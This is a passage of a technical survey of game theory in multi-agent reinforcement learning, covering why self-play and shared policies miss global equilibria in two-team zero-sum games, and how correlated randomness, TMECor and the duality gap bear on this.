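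$$D_i \le (1+\epsilon)(1+N)z + 2(C-N\epsilon)z - 1 \le (N+1+2C+\epsilon)z - 1 \le 0.$$

Every player therefore values 1 at least as highly as 0 at the first update. By preference preservation, no player becomes more likely to choose 0, so $z$ does not rise for any player. The condition then still holds at the second update and, by the same argument, at every later one. Since $z$ never exceeds its starting bound, it cannot approach 1, as convergence to all-0 would require.

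This rules out all-0 but does not prove that the team reaches all-1. A rule that keeps moving whenever the two values differ does reach all-1, because below the threshold the difference is negative and moves towards −1.

In the proof, each learner receives exact values, so estimation error does not contribute to the failure. A single no-regret learner that chose the whole team's joint action would avoid the failure, because its average play would approach all-0, the only global equilibrium.

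### How often a random start fails

The theorem also gives a failure probability of at least $1-\exp(-\Omega(N))$ for a randomly initialised team, where $\Omega(N)$ is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to $N$. The chance of avoiding failure therefore shrinks exponentially with team size. Random initialisation here means that each player's starting probability of choosing 0 is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

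The $N-1$ teammates all choose 0 with a probability equal to the product of their individual probabilities. A product of numbers is never larger than their average raised to the same power, so $z$ can exceed the threshold only if the teammates' average exceeds

$$\left(\frac{1}{N+1+2C+\epsilon}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

This bound approaches 1 as teams grow, but the average of many independent draws stays close to one half. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that such an average lies well above one half falls exponentially in the number of draws. The probability that this happens for at least one of the $N$ players is at most $N$ times as large, which is still exponentially small.

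With $N=10$, $C=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, any one player has about a 0.27% chance that its teammates start above the threshold, so at least 97% of random starts fail. With $N=3$ and $C=1.5$, the condition covers only about 15% of random starts. The theorem therefore gives almost no information about very small teams, where self-play may fail from far more than 15% of starts. In their 2025 journal version, Xu and colleagues again write that self-play misses the global equilibrium "with high probability", which is best read as a claim about large teams.

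### How willing the players must be

The theorem's threshold is only a safe bound. The point at which learning actually changes direction follows from the formula for $D_i$. In self-play the opponents' probabilities are those of the learner's own team, and player $i$'s own policy cancels out. If $s$ is the expected number of 1s among $i$'s teammates, what remains is

$$D_i = z\,\big[(1+\epsilon)(1+s) + w(C-N\epsilon)\big] - 1.$$

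Suppose that all players start with the same probability $p$ of choosing 0. Then $z = p^{N-1}$, $w = (1-p)^{N-1}$ and $s = (N-1)(1-p)$. For $N=3$, $C=1.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula becomes

$$D = 1.1\,p^2(3-2p) + 1.2\,p^2(1-p)^2 - 1,$$

which rises steadily with $p$ and crosses zero at about 0.78. Each player must begin by choosing 0 at least 78% of the time, or the team drifts to all-1, whatever the step size.

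At the crossing, all six players are indifferent between their actions, so the crossing is a third local equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Xu and colleagues write that the game has only two, which is correct for pure strategies. The mixed equilibrium matters only as a dividing line, because any small disturbance sends the players away from it to one side or the other.

The corresponding figures for larger teams, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ throughout, are:

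| Players per team | $C$ | Theorem 4.1 guarantees failure up to | Self-play succeeds above | Learning against a fixed all-1 team succeeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose each player in a team of three starts by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each player's teammates then both choose 0 a quarter of the time, which is above the theorem's limit of $1/7.1$, or about 14%. The theorem does not apply, but $D = -0.375$ and the team still moves towards 1. If every player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^Q$ and rescales at each update, the probability of choosing 0 falls from 0.50 to 0.41 after one update and 0.29 after two. The theorem applies from then on, and after five updates the probability is 0.03.

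This pattern also occurs in other games. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) compares an equilibrium's *basin*, the set of all starting points that lead to it, with the region where a simple payoff test guarantees convergence to it. In coordination games with two players and two actions, the two regions are the same. With more actions, the guaranteed region is generally smaller than the basin, but every run that ends at the equilibrium eventually enters that region.

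Players rarely start out identical, and their average starting probability does not predict the outcome. Suppose two players in a team of three choose 0 with probability 0.95 and the third does so with probability 0.30. The third player's teammates usually choose 0, which makes 0 worth about 0.09 more to it than 1. The other two each have a teammate who usually chooses 1, which makes 0 worth 0.44 less to them than 1. They therefore move away from 0 much faster than the third player moves towards it. After five updates under the same updating rule, their probability of choosing 0 has fallen to 0.73, while the third player's has risen to only 0.37. From that point on, all three prefer 1.

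### Why a fixed opponent helps

Now let the opposing team play all-1 and never change. In the formula for $D_i$, $W$ is 1, $M$ is $N$ and $Z$ is 0, which leaves

$$D_i = (N+C)\,z - 1.$$

A player prefers 0 when the probability that all its teammates choose 0 exceeds $1/(N+C)$. For identical players, this means that $p$ must exceed $(N+C)^{-1/(N-1)}$, which is 0.47 for the team of three and 0.75 for the team of ten. Three players who start by tossing coins now succeed. Under the same updating rule as before, their probability of choosing 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.53, 0.60 and 0.73, and reaches 0.99 after five updates. With the same start and the same rule, these players end at opposite equilibria depending only on whether the opponents move.

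The difference comes from the bracket that multiplies $z$ in both formulas for $D_i$, which measures how much a player gains by choosing 0 when its teammates do too. Against a fixed all-1 team of three, the bracket is always 4.5. In self-play it is 2.5 when everyone chooses 0 with probability 0.5, 1.64 when that probability is 0.78, and close to 1.1 when it is nearly 1. A team that switches from 1 to 0 gains mainly at the expense of opponents who still play 1. In self-play the opponents switch at the same rate, so the gain from cooperating shrinks as the team cooperates more.

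A team that moves toward all-1 does not get this reward back. A joint switch to 0 would earn the most reward once its opponents also play all-1, but by then the learner's teammates have stopped choosing 0 too.

Theorem 4.2 of Xu and colleagues generalises this. A start is *good* if learning from it leads to all-0. For any preference-preserving rule, every start that is good in self-play is also good against a fixed opponent that plays all-1 or all-0, and some starts are good only against the fixed opponent.

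If the fixed opponent plays all-0, $D_i$ is at least $\epsilon$ whatever the teammates do, so every start is good. If it plays all-1, we compare two teams that start with identical policies, one in self-play and the other against the fixed opponent. The bracket in self-play is never larger than $N+C$, so at the first update 0 looks at least as good to the players facing the fixed opponent as it does to the self-play players. By the monotone part of preference preservation, the players facing the fixed opponent are then at least as likely to choose 0 afterwards. Their $z$ is therefore at least as high at the next update, and the same argument applies at every later update. So if the self-play team reaches all-0, the other team does too.

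The self-play bracket is strictly below $N+C$ whenever teammates sometimes choose 0, so some starts are good only against the fixed team. If $z$ starts just above $1/(N+C)$, the team training against the fixed team moves up, while the team training in self-play moves down.

### Why a fixed opponent is not a cure

Fixing the opponents enlarges the set of good starts, but the set can still be very small. If ten players each toss a coin, any one player's nine teammates all choose 0 in an average of one round in 512. Against a fixed all-1 team, 0 is then worth 0.97 less than 1, so the team goes to all-1, as it would in self-play. The calculation for random starts still applies, with $1/(N+C)$ as the threshold. For $N=10$ and $C=3$, at least 98% of independently drawn starts fail against the fixed all-1 team, and by Theorem 4.2 self-play fails at least as often. Even with fixed opponents, each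 player has to average over its teammates' choices, and this problem grows with the size of the team.

Theorem 4.2 also covers only opponents that play all-0 or all-1. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) grows a population of policies by training each new one against a fixed mixture of the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues conclude from the theorem that PSRO has a much better chance than self-play of finding the better joint policy. But PSRO begins with a random policy and often trains against mixtures, and these can behave differently from all-1 in the game of three.

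If the fixed opponents toss coins, the players reach all-0 only if each starts with a probability above about 0.69 of playing 0. Learners that start by tossing coins end at all-1, which is the team best response to these opponents. It earns 0.94 on average, against 0.30 for all-0. If the opponents instead toss coins in half of the games and play all-1 in the other half, the team best response is all-0, which earns 0.90 against 0.47 for all-1. Learners that start by tossing coins still miss it, because playing 0 initially earns each of them 0.125 less than playing 1. They would have to start with a probability of 0.54 of playing 0. Fixing the opponent keeps the best response from changing, but how easily independent learners find it depends on the opponent.

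### Does the proof cover fictitious self-play?

Xu and colleagues say their theorem rules out fictitious self-play, among other methods, but their proof sets the opponent equal to the current policy, whereas fictitious self-play uses past opponents. In Heinrich and Silver's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), each player learns a best response to the average strategies of all the other players, which in a team game would include its teammates. As written, the proof doesn't cover past opponents or averaged teammates.

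The proof also works when opponents are drawn from past policies, because it only requires the opposing team to play all-0 no more often than the threshold allows. Suppose that the starting policy satisfies the theorem's condition. At the first update there is only one policy to draw from, so every player moves towards 1 or stays where it is. From then on, each older copy plays all-0 no more often than the starting policy did, and so does any mixture of copies. The bounds on $Z$, $M$ and $zW + wZ$ therefore still hold, $D_i$ is still not positive, and the induction continues. The result also holds when averaging over teammates' past strategies, since each teammate's average probability of choosing 0 is at most its starting value. For the same reason, the average policy, which fictitious self-play normally outputs, cannot converge to all-0.

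The crossing points do not carry over exactly to fictitious self-play, where the opponents lag behind, because they assume that learners and opponents have the same $p$. The coin-tossing team of three still ends at all-1. As its probability of choosing 0 falls below one half, the older copies it meets have probabilities between its current value and one half, and $D$ is −0.375 or lower for every such pairing. For a team that starts just below 0.78, the outcome could depend on how much weight the method gives to old copies.

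### How much depends on the design of the game

Xu and colleagues devised the game to motivate their training method, Fictitious Cross-Play, and chose payoffs that make the failure severe. The constant $\epsilon$ matters most. A player who alone leaves all-0 loses only $\epsilon$, and this loss is all that keeps the last undecided players moving towards all-0. If $\epsilon$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 in the game of three, the start that self-play needs rises from 0.78 to 0.92. If $\epsilon$ were zero, self-play would reach all-0 only by starting there. The size of the prize, $C$, matters much less. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers the required start only from 0.78 to 0.74, because in self-play a team rarely plays all-0 while its opponents play all-1.

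The trap's existence depends much less on how the players learn than its size does. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) studies the follow-the-regularised-leader family of learning algorithms in arbitrary finite games. These learners add up the estimated payoffs of each action and play the mixture that does best on those totals, minus a penalty for committing too heavily to one action. They may see only noisy payoffs, or only the payoff of the action they took. An equilibrium is *strict* if any player who alone changed strategy would do worse. With suitable step sizes, learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and no mixed equilibrium has this property.

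All-1 is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates from it alone loses a full point. It therefore attracts these learners even when they have to estimate their rewards from experience, a case Theorem 4.1 does not consider. The same holds for any strict local equilibrium in any finite team game, even if the team could do better together. All-0 is also strict, by a margin of $\epsilon$, so a team that starts close enough to it stays there. Giannou and colleagues do not determine how close the team must start, but in Xu and colleagues' game the choice of $\epsilon$ controls that distance.

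A single game in which several standard methods miss the only global equilibrium is enough to show that their two-player guarantees do not extend to teams, even if the game is artificial and atypical. The theorems leave open the empirical question of how often self-play misses the global equilibrium in games that were not designed to make it do so.

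## What shared policies cannot express

In Xu and colleagues' game, self-play misses a joint policy that the players could easily represent, since each only has to choose 0. A team can also fail because its training method cannot represent the joint policy it needs. A better starting point, a different learning rate or a fixed opponent will not help the team reach that policy. This limitation most often comes from *policy sharing*, in which all teammates use one policy network.

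### Why teammates share a policy

Policy sharing saves computation. A football team that shares a policy trains one network instead of eleven, and that network learns from all eleven players in every match. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, write that sharing cuts training time to tractable levels, but they found that its benefit depends heavily on the environment.

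Sharing a policy also lets a team change direction together. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this in a synchronisation game, which gives the highest reward when all agents choose the same action. In a ten-round version, 16 agents with separate policies averaged a reward of 0.07, while 16 with one shared policy averaged the maximum of 1.

The advantage is smaller when a team learns in small steps. In Zhu and colleagues' game, two teammates who both choose A with probability $p$ earn $15p^2 - 12p$ on average, which falls as $p$ increases to 2/5 and rises after that. Independent learners have the same threshold. A shared policy that starts at $p = 1/3$ and follows the slope therefore also ends at $p = 0$. From there, the team finds the payoff of 3 at $p = 1$ only if it compares distant values of $p$.

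### One distribution for two players

Suppose that two teammates share a policy network and see the same thing, and that the network has no input indicating which of them it controls. Each then independently chooses $a$ with the same probability $x$ and $b$ with probability $1-x$. The team plays $(a,b)$, where player 1 chooses $a$ and player 2 chooses $b$, with probability $x(1-x)$. Playing it every time would require player 1 always to choose $a$ and player 2 never to choose it, which the shared network can't represent. The probability of $(a,b)$ is at most 1/4, at $x = 1/2$, and the team then plays $(b,a)$ just as often.

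A team could also keep several shared policies and draw one before each game for everyone to follow. This does not raise the limit, because each policy plays $(a,b)$ at most a quarter of the time, so their average does too. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* notes that in any team game, sharing a policy excludes every pure joint action in which two teammates act differently.

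The exclusion matters only if the team needs one of those joint actions. In the 2-against-2 game, team 1 can produce its equilibrium mixture of (0,0) and (1,1) by drawing one of two shared policies. Team 2 cannot produce its mixture, which includes (0,1) but not (1,0), because shared policies always play the two equally often.

### Rock-paper-scissors with two roles

In a game from *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games*, two teams of two play rock-paper-scissors, and the players' choices of $a$ or $b$ determine their team's move. Teammates who share a policy cannot play one of the three moves they need.

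| | Player 2 chooses $a$ | Player 2 chooses $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses $a$** | Rock | Paper |
| **Player 1 chooses $b$** | Scissors | Scissors |

The winning team gets 1, the losing team gets -1, and both teams get 0 for a draw. In the global equilibrium, each team plays the three moves equally often. Its players can do this by randomising independently, with player 1 choosing $b$ a third of the time and player 2 choosing $b$ half the time.

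A shared policy plays Rock with probability $x^2$, Paper with probability $x(1-x)$ and Scissors with probability $1-x$. Against a team that always plays Rock, it earns

$$x(1-x) - (1-x) = -(1-x)^2.$$

The best a shared policy can do is 0, at $x = 1$, which is Rock again. A method that keeps adding best responses, such as PSRO, then stops because there is no new policy to add, although $(a,b)$ would win every game.

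The starting policy makes no difference. If the opponents share a policy that chooses $a$ with probability $y$, Rock earns more than the shared policy $x$ by

$$(1-x)\,\big[1 - 3y + 3y^2 + x(2-3y)\big],$$

which is never negative. Rock is therefore the best shared reply to every shared policy, and so also to every mixture of them. Two teams that can use only shared policies have a single equilibrium, in which both always play Rock. Either team could win every game by switching to Paper, so team exploitability there is 2, the highest value possible in this game.

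A shared policy with $x = 2/3$ would be much safer. It plays Rock 4/9 of the time, Paper 2/9 and Scissors 1/3, and a perfectly coordinated opponent gains an average of only 1/9 of a point per game against it. No mixture of shared policies does better in the worst case. But it loses 1/9 of a point per game to Rock, so training against other shared policies replaces it with a policy that a coordinated team beats every time.

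The shared policy stops at Rock, which is not even a local equilibrium, because player 2 alone can turn Rock into Paper. Independent learners would therefore leave Rock, but they can get stuck at Scissors. If both teams play $(b,b)$, player 2's choice has no effect, and player 1 does worse by switching to $a$ as long as player 2 chooses $b$ more than half the time. To win, both players must switch to $a$ together, which a shared best response does in one step.

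In an experiment with this game, Team-PSRO, a version of PSRO in which teammates share policies, stayed around Rock. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* also reports a game whose global equilibrium requires one member of each team to randomise while the other always plays the same action. One team has to play a mismatched joint action 40% of the time and the other 60%, both above the limit of a quarter. Team-PSRO stopped with an exploitability of about 2.95, while a variant that trains a separate policy for each player reached an exploitability below one millionth.

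### What a shared optimum guarantees

Emmons and colleagues proved that no single player can improve on a local optimum among shared policies if teammates are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their strategies leaves the team's reward unchanged. The failure at Rock does not contradict this theorem, because the teammates there are not interchangeable.

The proof uses this assumption. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and let every teammate shift a small probability $\eta$ to that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is proportional to $\eta$, while the chance that two or more do is at most proportional to $\eta^2$. If $\eta is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from several players switching at once. A small change therefore improves the shared policy, so it was not a local optimum.

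In the game with roles, the effect of a single switch depends on which player makes it. When both teams play Rock, player 2 wins a point by switching to $b$, while player 1 loses one. If both shift probability $\eta$ to $b$, these effects cancel, leaving an expected loss of $\eta^2$.

Even when teammates are interchangeable, the theorem does not rule out improvements that require them to change policy together. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. Under the best shared policy, each taxi tosses its own coin to choose a group, and they earn 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other is equally likely to serve either group, but together they can earn 2 by choosing different groups. The coin-tossing is also unstable. If one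 taxi favours a group even slightly, its partner does better by always serving the other group.

Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside a class of degenerate games, a shared local optimum is stable under small joint changes only if it is deterministic rather than mixed. They also ran two learning algorithms on randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, and kept the best solution found for each game. When payoffs were uniformly random, the best solution was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games. In coordination games, where the highest payoffs always go to identical actions, it was never mixed. Real games may resemble neither kind, so these results show that instability can be common, but not how common it is in practice.

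Even when the best shared policy is deterministic, a team can do better with different roles. In another example from the same paper, ten robots earn 1 if all choose $a$, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$, and nothing otherwise. The best shared policy always chooses $a$. Small changes to the robots' individual policies do not improve on it, but the team earns more if one robot switches to $b$ and the other nine switch to $c$ together.

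### How much sharing can cost

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the loss can grow exponentially with the size of the team. In their example, an even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. A shared policy that chooses 0 with probability $\theta$ earns

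$$2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2},$$

which is highest at $\theta = 1/2$, where it equals $2/2^n$. That is half the optimum for two agents and 1/512 of it for ten.

The loss is this large because the reward specifies which agents must choose 0. If the team earned 1 whenever any half of its members chose 0, ten agents choosing 0 or 1 by coin toss would succeed about 25% of the time. With more roles to fill, the loss can grow exponentially even if any agent may take any role. If ten agents must all choose different actions out of ten, the best shared policy picks uniformly at random and succeeds only about 0.04% of the time.

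Kuba and colleagues also tested shared policies with their own algorithm, which updates agents one after another. They used two tasks from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, one with two agents and one with six, in which each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body. With sharing, the algorithm converged to worse policies, especially in the six-agent task, but it still outperformed MAPPO.

How much policy sharing works best depends on the task. *FP3O* (2023) reports that MAPPO with full sharing performed best among the existing methods on a set of cooperative StarCraft battles, while algorithms did best on Multi-Agent MuJoCo with separate or partly shared policies.

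In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) derive conditions under which a team gains from giving its agents different roles. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. Suppose a task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is its lowest task score. Four agents with four tasks then get a reward of 1 if each takes a different task, but at most 1/4 if all divide their effort identically. If a task's score is instead the *smallest* effort any agent puts into it, every agent has to contribute, and the team loses no reward by behaving identically. More generally, Amir and colleagues prove that different roles bring no gain if no task's score ever falls when agents spread the same total effort more evenly among themselves.

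### Telling teammates apart

The usual answer to these objections is to add an identity number to each player's observation, to identify which player the network controls. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that this removes the restriction. If no two agents can ever have the same observation, each observation identifies its agent, so a single policy can reproduce any set of individual policies. Identity numbers guarantee that the observations differ, so in rock-paper-scissors with roles, one network can choose $a$ for player 1 and $b$ for player 2.

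Terry and colleagues describe their result as allowing convergence to optimal policies, but they prove only that a single optimal policy exists, and training may not find it. Tessera and colleagues tested this in a specialisation game with as many actions as agents, where an agent earns $1/k$ if $k$ agents, including itself, choose its action. When the agents played once, a shared policy that was given agent identities stayed near the optimum as the team grew. It did much worse in a ten-round version where every agent also saw everyone's previous actions. The last column below gives the reward for choosing uniformly at random, which is $1-(1-1/n)^n$ for $n$ agents.

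| Agents | Separate policies | Shared policy | Shared policy with identities | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The plain shared policy earned about $1/n$, which is what agents earn when they all choose the same action. Giving it agent identities helped, but the team still earned less than it would have by choosing at random. Separate policies did better, but with 16 agents they earned no more than random choice, so they had hardly learned to specialise.

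Tessera and colleagues attribute the poor result with identities to conflicting updates. Agents with the same observation need to act differently, so an update that improves one agent's behaviour can worsen another's. When they removed the observations and left only the identities, the conflict almost disappeared and the reward rose for every team size. Most tasks require observations, so they trained a second network that converts each agent's identity into the weights of that agent's policy. In a task where four agents have to collect different pieces of food, this method performed as well as separate policies. An ordinary shared network with identities did worse, even with as many parameters.

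Policies that rely on identity numbers also cannot generalise to new robots, as *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) points out. In its experiments, a shared network with both memory and identities needed less experience than separate policies but learned less varied behaviour.

A single policy can sometimes make teammates act differently because they observe different things, as when a defender is near its own goal and a striker is near the other. Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of separate networks disappeared as they let agents sense more of their surroundings, including one another.

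*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested this in StarCraft battles by removing unit types from a shared network's input. Removing only an agent's own type did much less harm than also removing its teammates' types, which reduced the win rate to zero on a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots. On that map, the teammates' types reveal an agent's own. If they are one Stalker and three Zealots, the agent must be the other Stalker.

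Memory can help identical teammates who play repeatedly. Suppose the two taxis face the same choice ten times, and each remembers both taxis' past choices. Both can toss a coin until they happen to choose different groups, and then repeat those choices. On average, they choose the same group about once before splitting up, so they earn about 19 in total, compared with 15 if they toss coins every time. In rock-paper-scissors with roles, the players also need to learn which of them is player 1. If one chooses $a$, the other chooses $b$ and the team plays Paper, the one that chose $b$ must be player 2. Neither method works in a game with a single simultaneous move, because there are no past rounds to remember.

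Even when identities work perfectly, they only give the team the options that separate policies would have, so the team can still get stuck at a local equilibrium, such as Scissors in the game with roles. Identities are enough to represent that game's global equilibrium because it only requires the players to randomise separately. In another team version of rock-paper-scissors, separate randomisation is not enough.

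## Why the global equilibrium may need coordinated randomness

A global equilibrium can require a team to play several joint actions in fixed proportions. Teammates who randomise separately cannot produce every set of proportions, so in some games they cannot play any global equilibrium, however well they learn. Xu and colleagues give a small example, a version of rock-paper-scissors without roles.

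### Rock-paper-scissors with interchangeable players

Two teams of two play against each other, and each player chooses 0 or 1. A team plays Rock if both members choose 0, Scissors if both choose 1, and Paper if they choose differently. The winning team gets 1, the losing team gets −1, and a draw gives both teams 0.

Xu and colleagues use these moves when they analyse the game. Their definition swaps Paper and Scissors, but this only exchanges the names of actions 0 and 1.

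As in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a team is safe from exploitation only if it plays each move a third of the time, so both teams do this in the only global equilibrium. Suppose the two teammates independently choose 0 with probabilities $x$ and $y$. They play Rock with probability $xy$ and Scissors with probability $(1-x)(1-y)$. These are equal only if $x + y = 1$, and then Rock has probability $x(1-x)$, which is at most 1/4, so teammates who randomise independently can't play each move a third of the time.

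To see how close they can come, let $m$ be the average of $x$ and $y$. The team's average reward is $1-2m$ against Paper and $3xy-2m$ against Scissors. Since $xy$ is at most $m^2$, the reward against Scissors is at most $3m^2-2m$. This bound equals $1-2m$ at $m = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, where both are

$$1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx -0.155.$$

If $m$ is higher, the team does worse against Paper. If it is lower, the team does worse against Scissors, until $m$ falls below about 0.09. Below that, the team plays Scissors so often that it loses more than 0.6 points per game to Rock. The team's best guarantee is therefore −0.155 points per game, which it achieves if each player chooses 0 with probability 0.577. It then plays Rock 33% of the time, Paper 49% and Scissors 18%.

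A perfectly coordinated opponent can therefore win at least 0.155 points per game against any team whose players randomise separately. If both teams' players randomise separately, team exploitability is at least 0.31, so the profile is not a global equilibrium.

A shared random draw solves this problem. Before each game, the team can draw one of the joint actions (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) with equal probability, and each player then plays its part. The shared draw needs only two outcomes. With probability 1/3 both players choose 0, and otherwise one player chooses 1 while the other tosses its own coin. In this game, a team with a shared policy can also solve the problem by tossing separate coins in two thirds of its games and playing (0,0) and (1,1) in a sixth each.

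Independent learners in self-play do not even settle at the best separate mixture. If the opposing team is a copy of player 1's own team, player 1 gains

$$3y(1-y) - 1$$

by choosing 0 instead of 1, where $y$ is its partner's probability of choosing 0. This is never above −1/4. Whatever the starting policies, every player prefers 1, and both teams drift to Scissors, as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Always playing Scissors is a local equilibrium, because a player who switches alone turns its team's move into Paper, which loses. If both teammates switched, they would play Rock and win every game.

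### What separate players can guarantee

Game theorists have a name for the best that such players can do. von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a team that faces a single adversary. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, the teammates choose separate mixed strategies $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that maximise the reward they can be sure of, whatever the adversary's strategy $y$:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_N}\ \min_{y}\ U(x_1,\dots,x_N,y).$$

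In the rock-paper-scissors game, suppose a single adversary replaces the opposing team and picks Rock, Paper or Scissors directly. The team-maxmin strategy is for both teammates to choose 0 with probability 0.577. If the adversary plays Paper 42% of the time and Scissors 58%, each teammate earns the same by choosing 0 or 1. No player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

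This is an instance of von Stengel and Koller's main result, that for every team-maxmin strategy, the adversary has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with it. No Nash equilibrium of such a game gives the team a higher payoff, and all team-maxmin equilibria have the same value. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies, under conditions on the strategy sets and payoffs.

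The result does not extend to two teams. If both teams in rock-paper-scissors use the 0.577 mixture, every player gains by choosing 1 more often, so the teams' safest strategies do not form even a local equilibrium.

### How a shared draw turns a team into one player

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) defines the *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation* (TMECor) for teams that can correlate their strategies before play but cannot communicate during it. A correlation device draws a joint plan at random and gives each teammate its own part.

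Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, compares coordinated randomness to a team writing several complete plans, putting each in an envelope and picking one at random just before the game. The teammates don't have to meet for each draw if they share a signal such as a clock, because each can feed it into the same random number generator and get the same envelope. The opponents must not learn which envelope was picked, because in rock-paper-scissors, for example, that would let them win every game.

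Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over the team's joint plans $(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$. The team then solves

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{y}\ \sum_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N} \mu(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\, U(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N,y).$$

A team that chooses a distribution $\mu$ over joint plans acts as a single player whose actions are those plans. The reward is linear in $\mu$, and any weighted average of two such distributions is also a distribution over plans. Von Neumann's minimax theorem requires these conditions, so the game again has a single value, and a pair of strategies that achieves it is a global equilibrium. For teams that can correlate in this way, TMECor and global equilibrium are the same.

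Strategies in which players randomise independently fail the averaging condition. For example, two players can both always choose 0, or both always choose 1. Averaging these two joint strategies gives (0,0) half the time and (1,1) the other half, which independent players cannot produce. The minimax theorem therefore does not apply to this set of strategies.

Methods that keep a population of policies, such as PSRO, already provide the shared draw, because the team draws one joint policy from the population at the start of each game and every member follows it. Averaging each player's policies separately would remove this coordination. Suppose a population contains (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) with equal weights. If the team draws one of them, it plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. If each player instead follows its own average policy, player 1 chooses 0 two thirds of the time and player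 2 chooses it one third of the time. The team then plays Paper in 5 games out of 9 and loses an average of a third of a point per game against Scissors, which is worse than the −0.155 that players can guarantee when they randomise independently.

### The duality gap

Without a shared random draw, the outcome depends on which team has to reveal its strategy first. In rock-paper-scissors, if team 1 commits to separate mixed strategies and team 2 then replies, team 1 gets at most −0.155. If team 2 commits and team 1 replies, team 1 gets at least 0.155. The *duality gap* is the difference between what a team can get by replying and by committing, which is 0.31 here.

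That is also the lowest team exploitability found above, and the match is no accident. For any profile of separate strategies $(x, y)$, with $U$ the reward of team 1, team exploitability is

$$\max_{x'} U(x',y) - \min_{y'} U(x,y').$$

The first term depends only on team 2's strategy and the second only on team 1's, so each team's strategy can be optimised separately. The minimum of the whole expression is the duality gap. A global equilibrium in which agents randomise independently therefore exists if and only if the gap is zero.

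The gap is zero in Xu and colleagues' game with the all-0 equilibrium, because that equilibrium is pure. In the 2-against-2 game from the opening section, the gap is 0.25. Team 1's players can guarantee at most 1 when acting separately, by always choosing 0, but they can guarantee 1.25 with a shared draw. Team 2 needs no shared draw, so the whole gap comes from team 1. The lowest exploitability that independent learners could reach in that game is 0.25, compared with 1 when everyone always chooses 0.

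Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, calculated how large the gap can become. They scale payoffs so that the largest is 1 in absolute value, which means that no gap can exceed 2. With $k$ players per team and two actions each, the largest possible gap is

$$2\,(1 - 2^{1-k}).$$

The largest gap is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two, 1.5 for teams of three and about 1.998 for teams of eleven. With more actions, it also approaches 2 exponentially fast as teams grow.

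A team version of matching pennies shows why a team may need coordinated randomness. Each team has $k$ players, who each choose 0 or 1, and a team is unanimous if all its players choose the same action. If both teams are unanimous, team A wins when their actions match and team B wins when they differ. A unanimous team always beats a divided one, and two divided teams draw. If team A's players commit first to mixed strategies and randomise independently, then they all choose 0 with probability at most $2^{-k}$, or they all choose 1 with probability at most $2^{-k}$. Team B can unanimously play whichever action team A is less likely to agree on, and so win with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. By the same argument, team A wins almost always if team B has to commit first. If the players on each team could instead all follow one shared coin toss, each team would win half the time.

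However, a large gap requires a carefully built game. Schulman and Vazirani (2017) point out in the conference version of the paper that their examples are highly structured, and they leave open which natural conditions would keep the gap small.

### The price of uncorrelation

A game from Farina's lecture notes shows how much a team loses by randomising separately, and how much more it can lose at a bad local equilibrium. Two teammates and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails without seeing the others' pennies. The opponent pays the team 1 if all three pennies match, and nothing otherwise.

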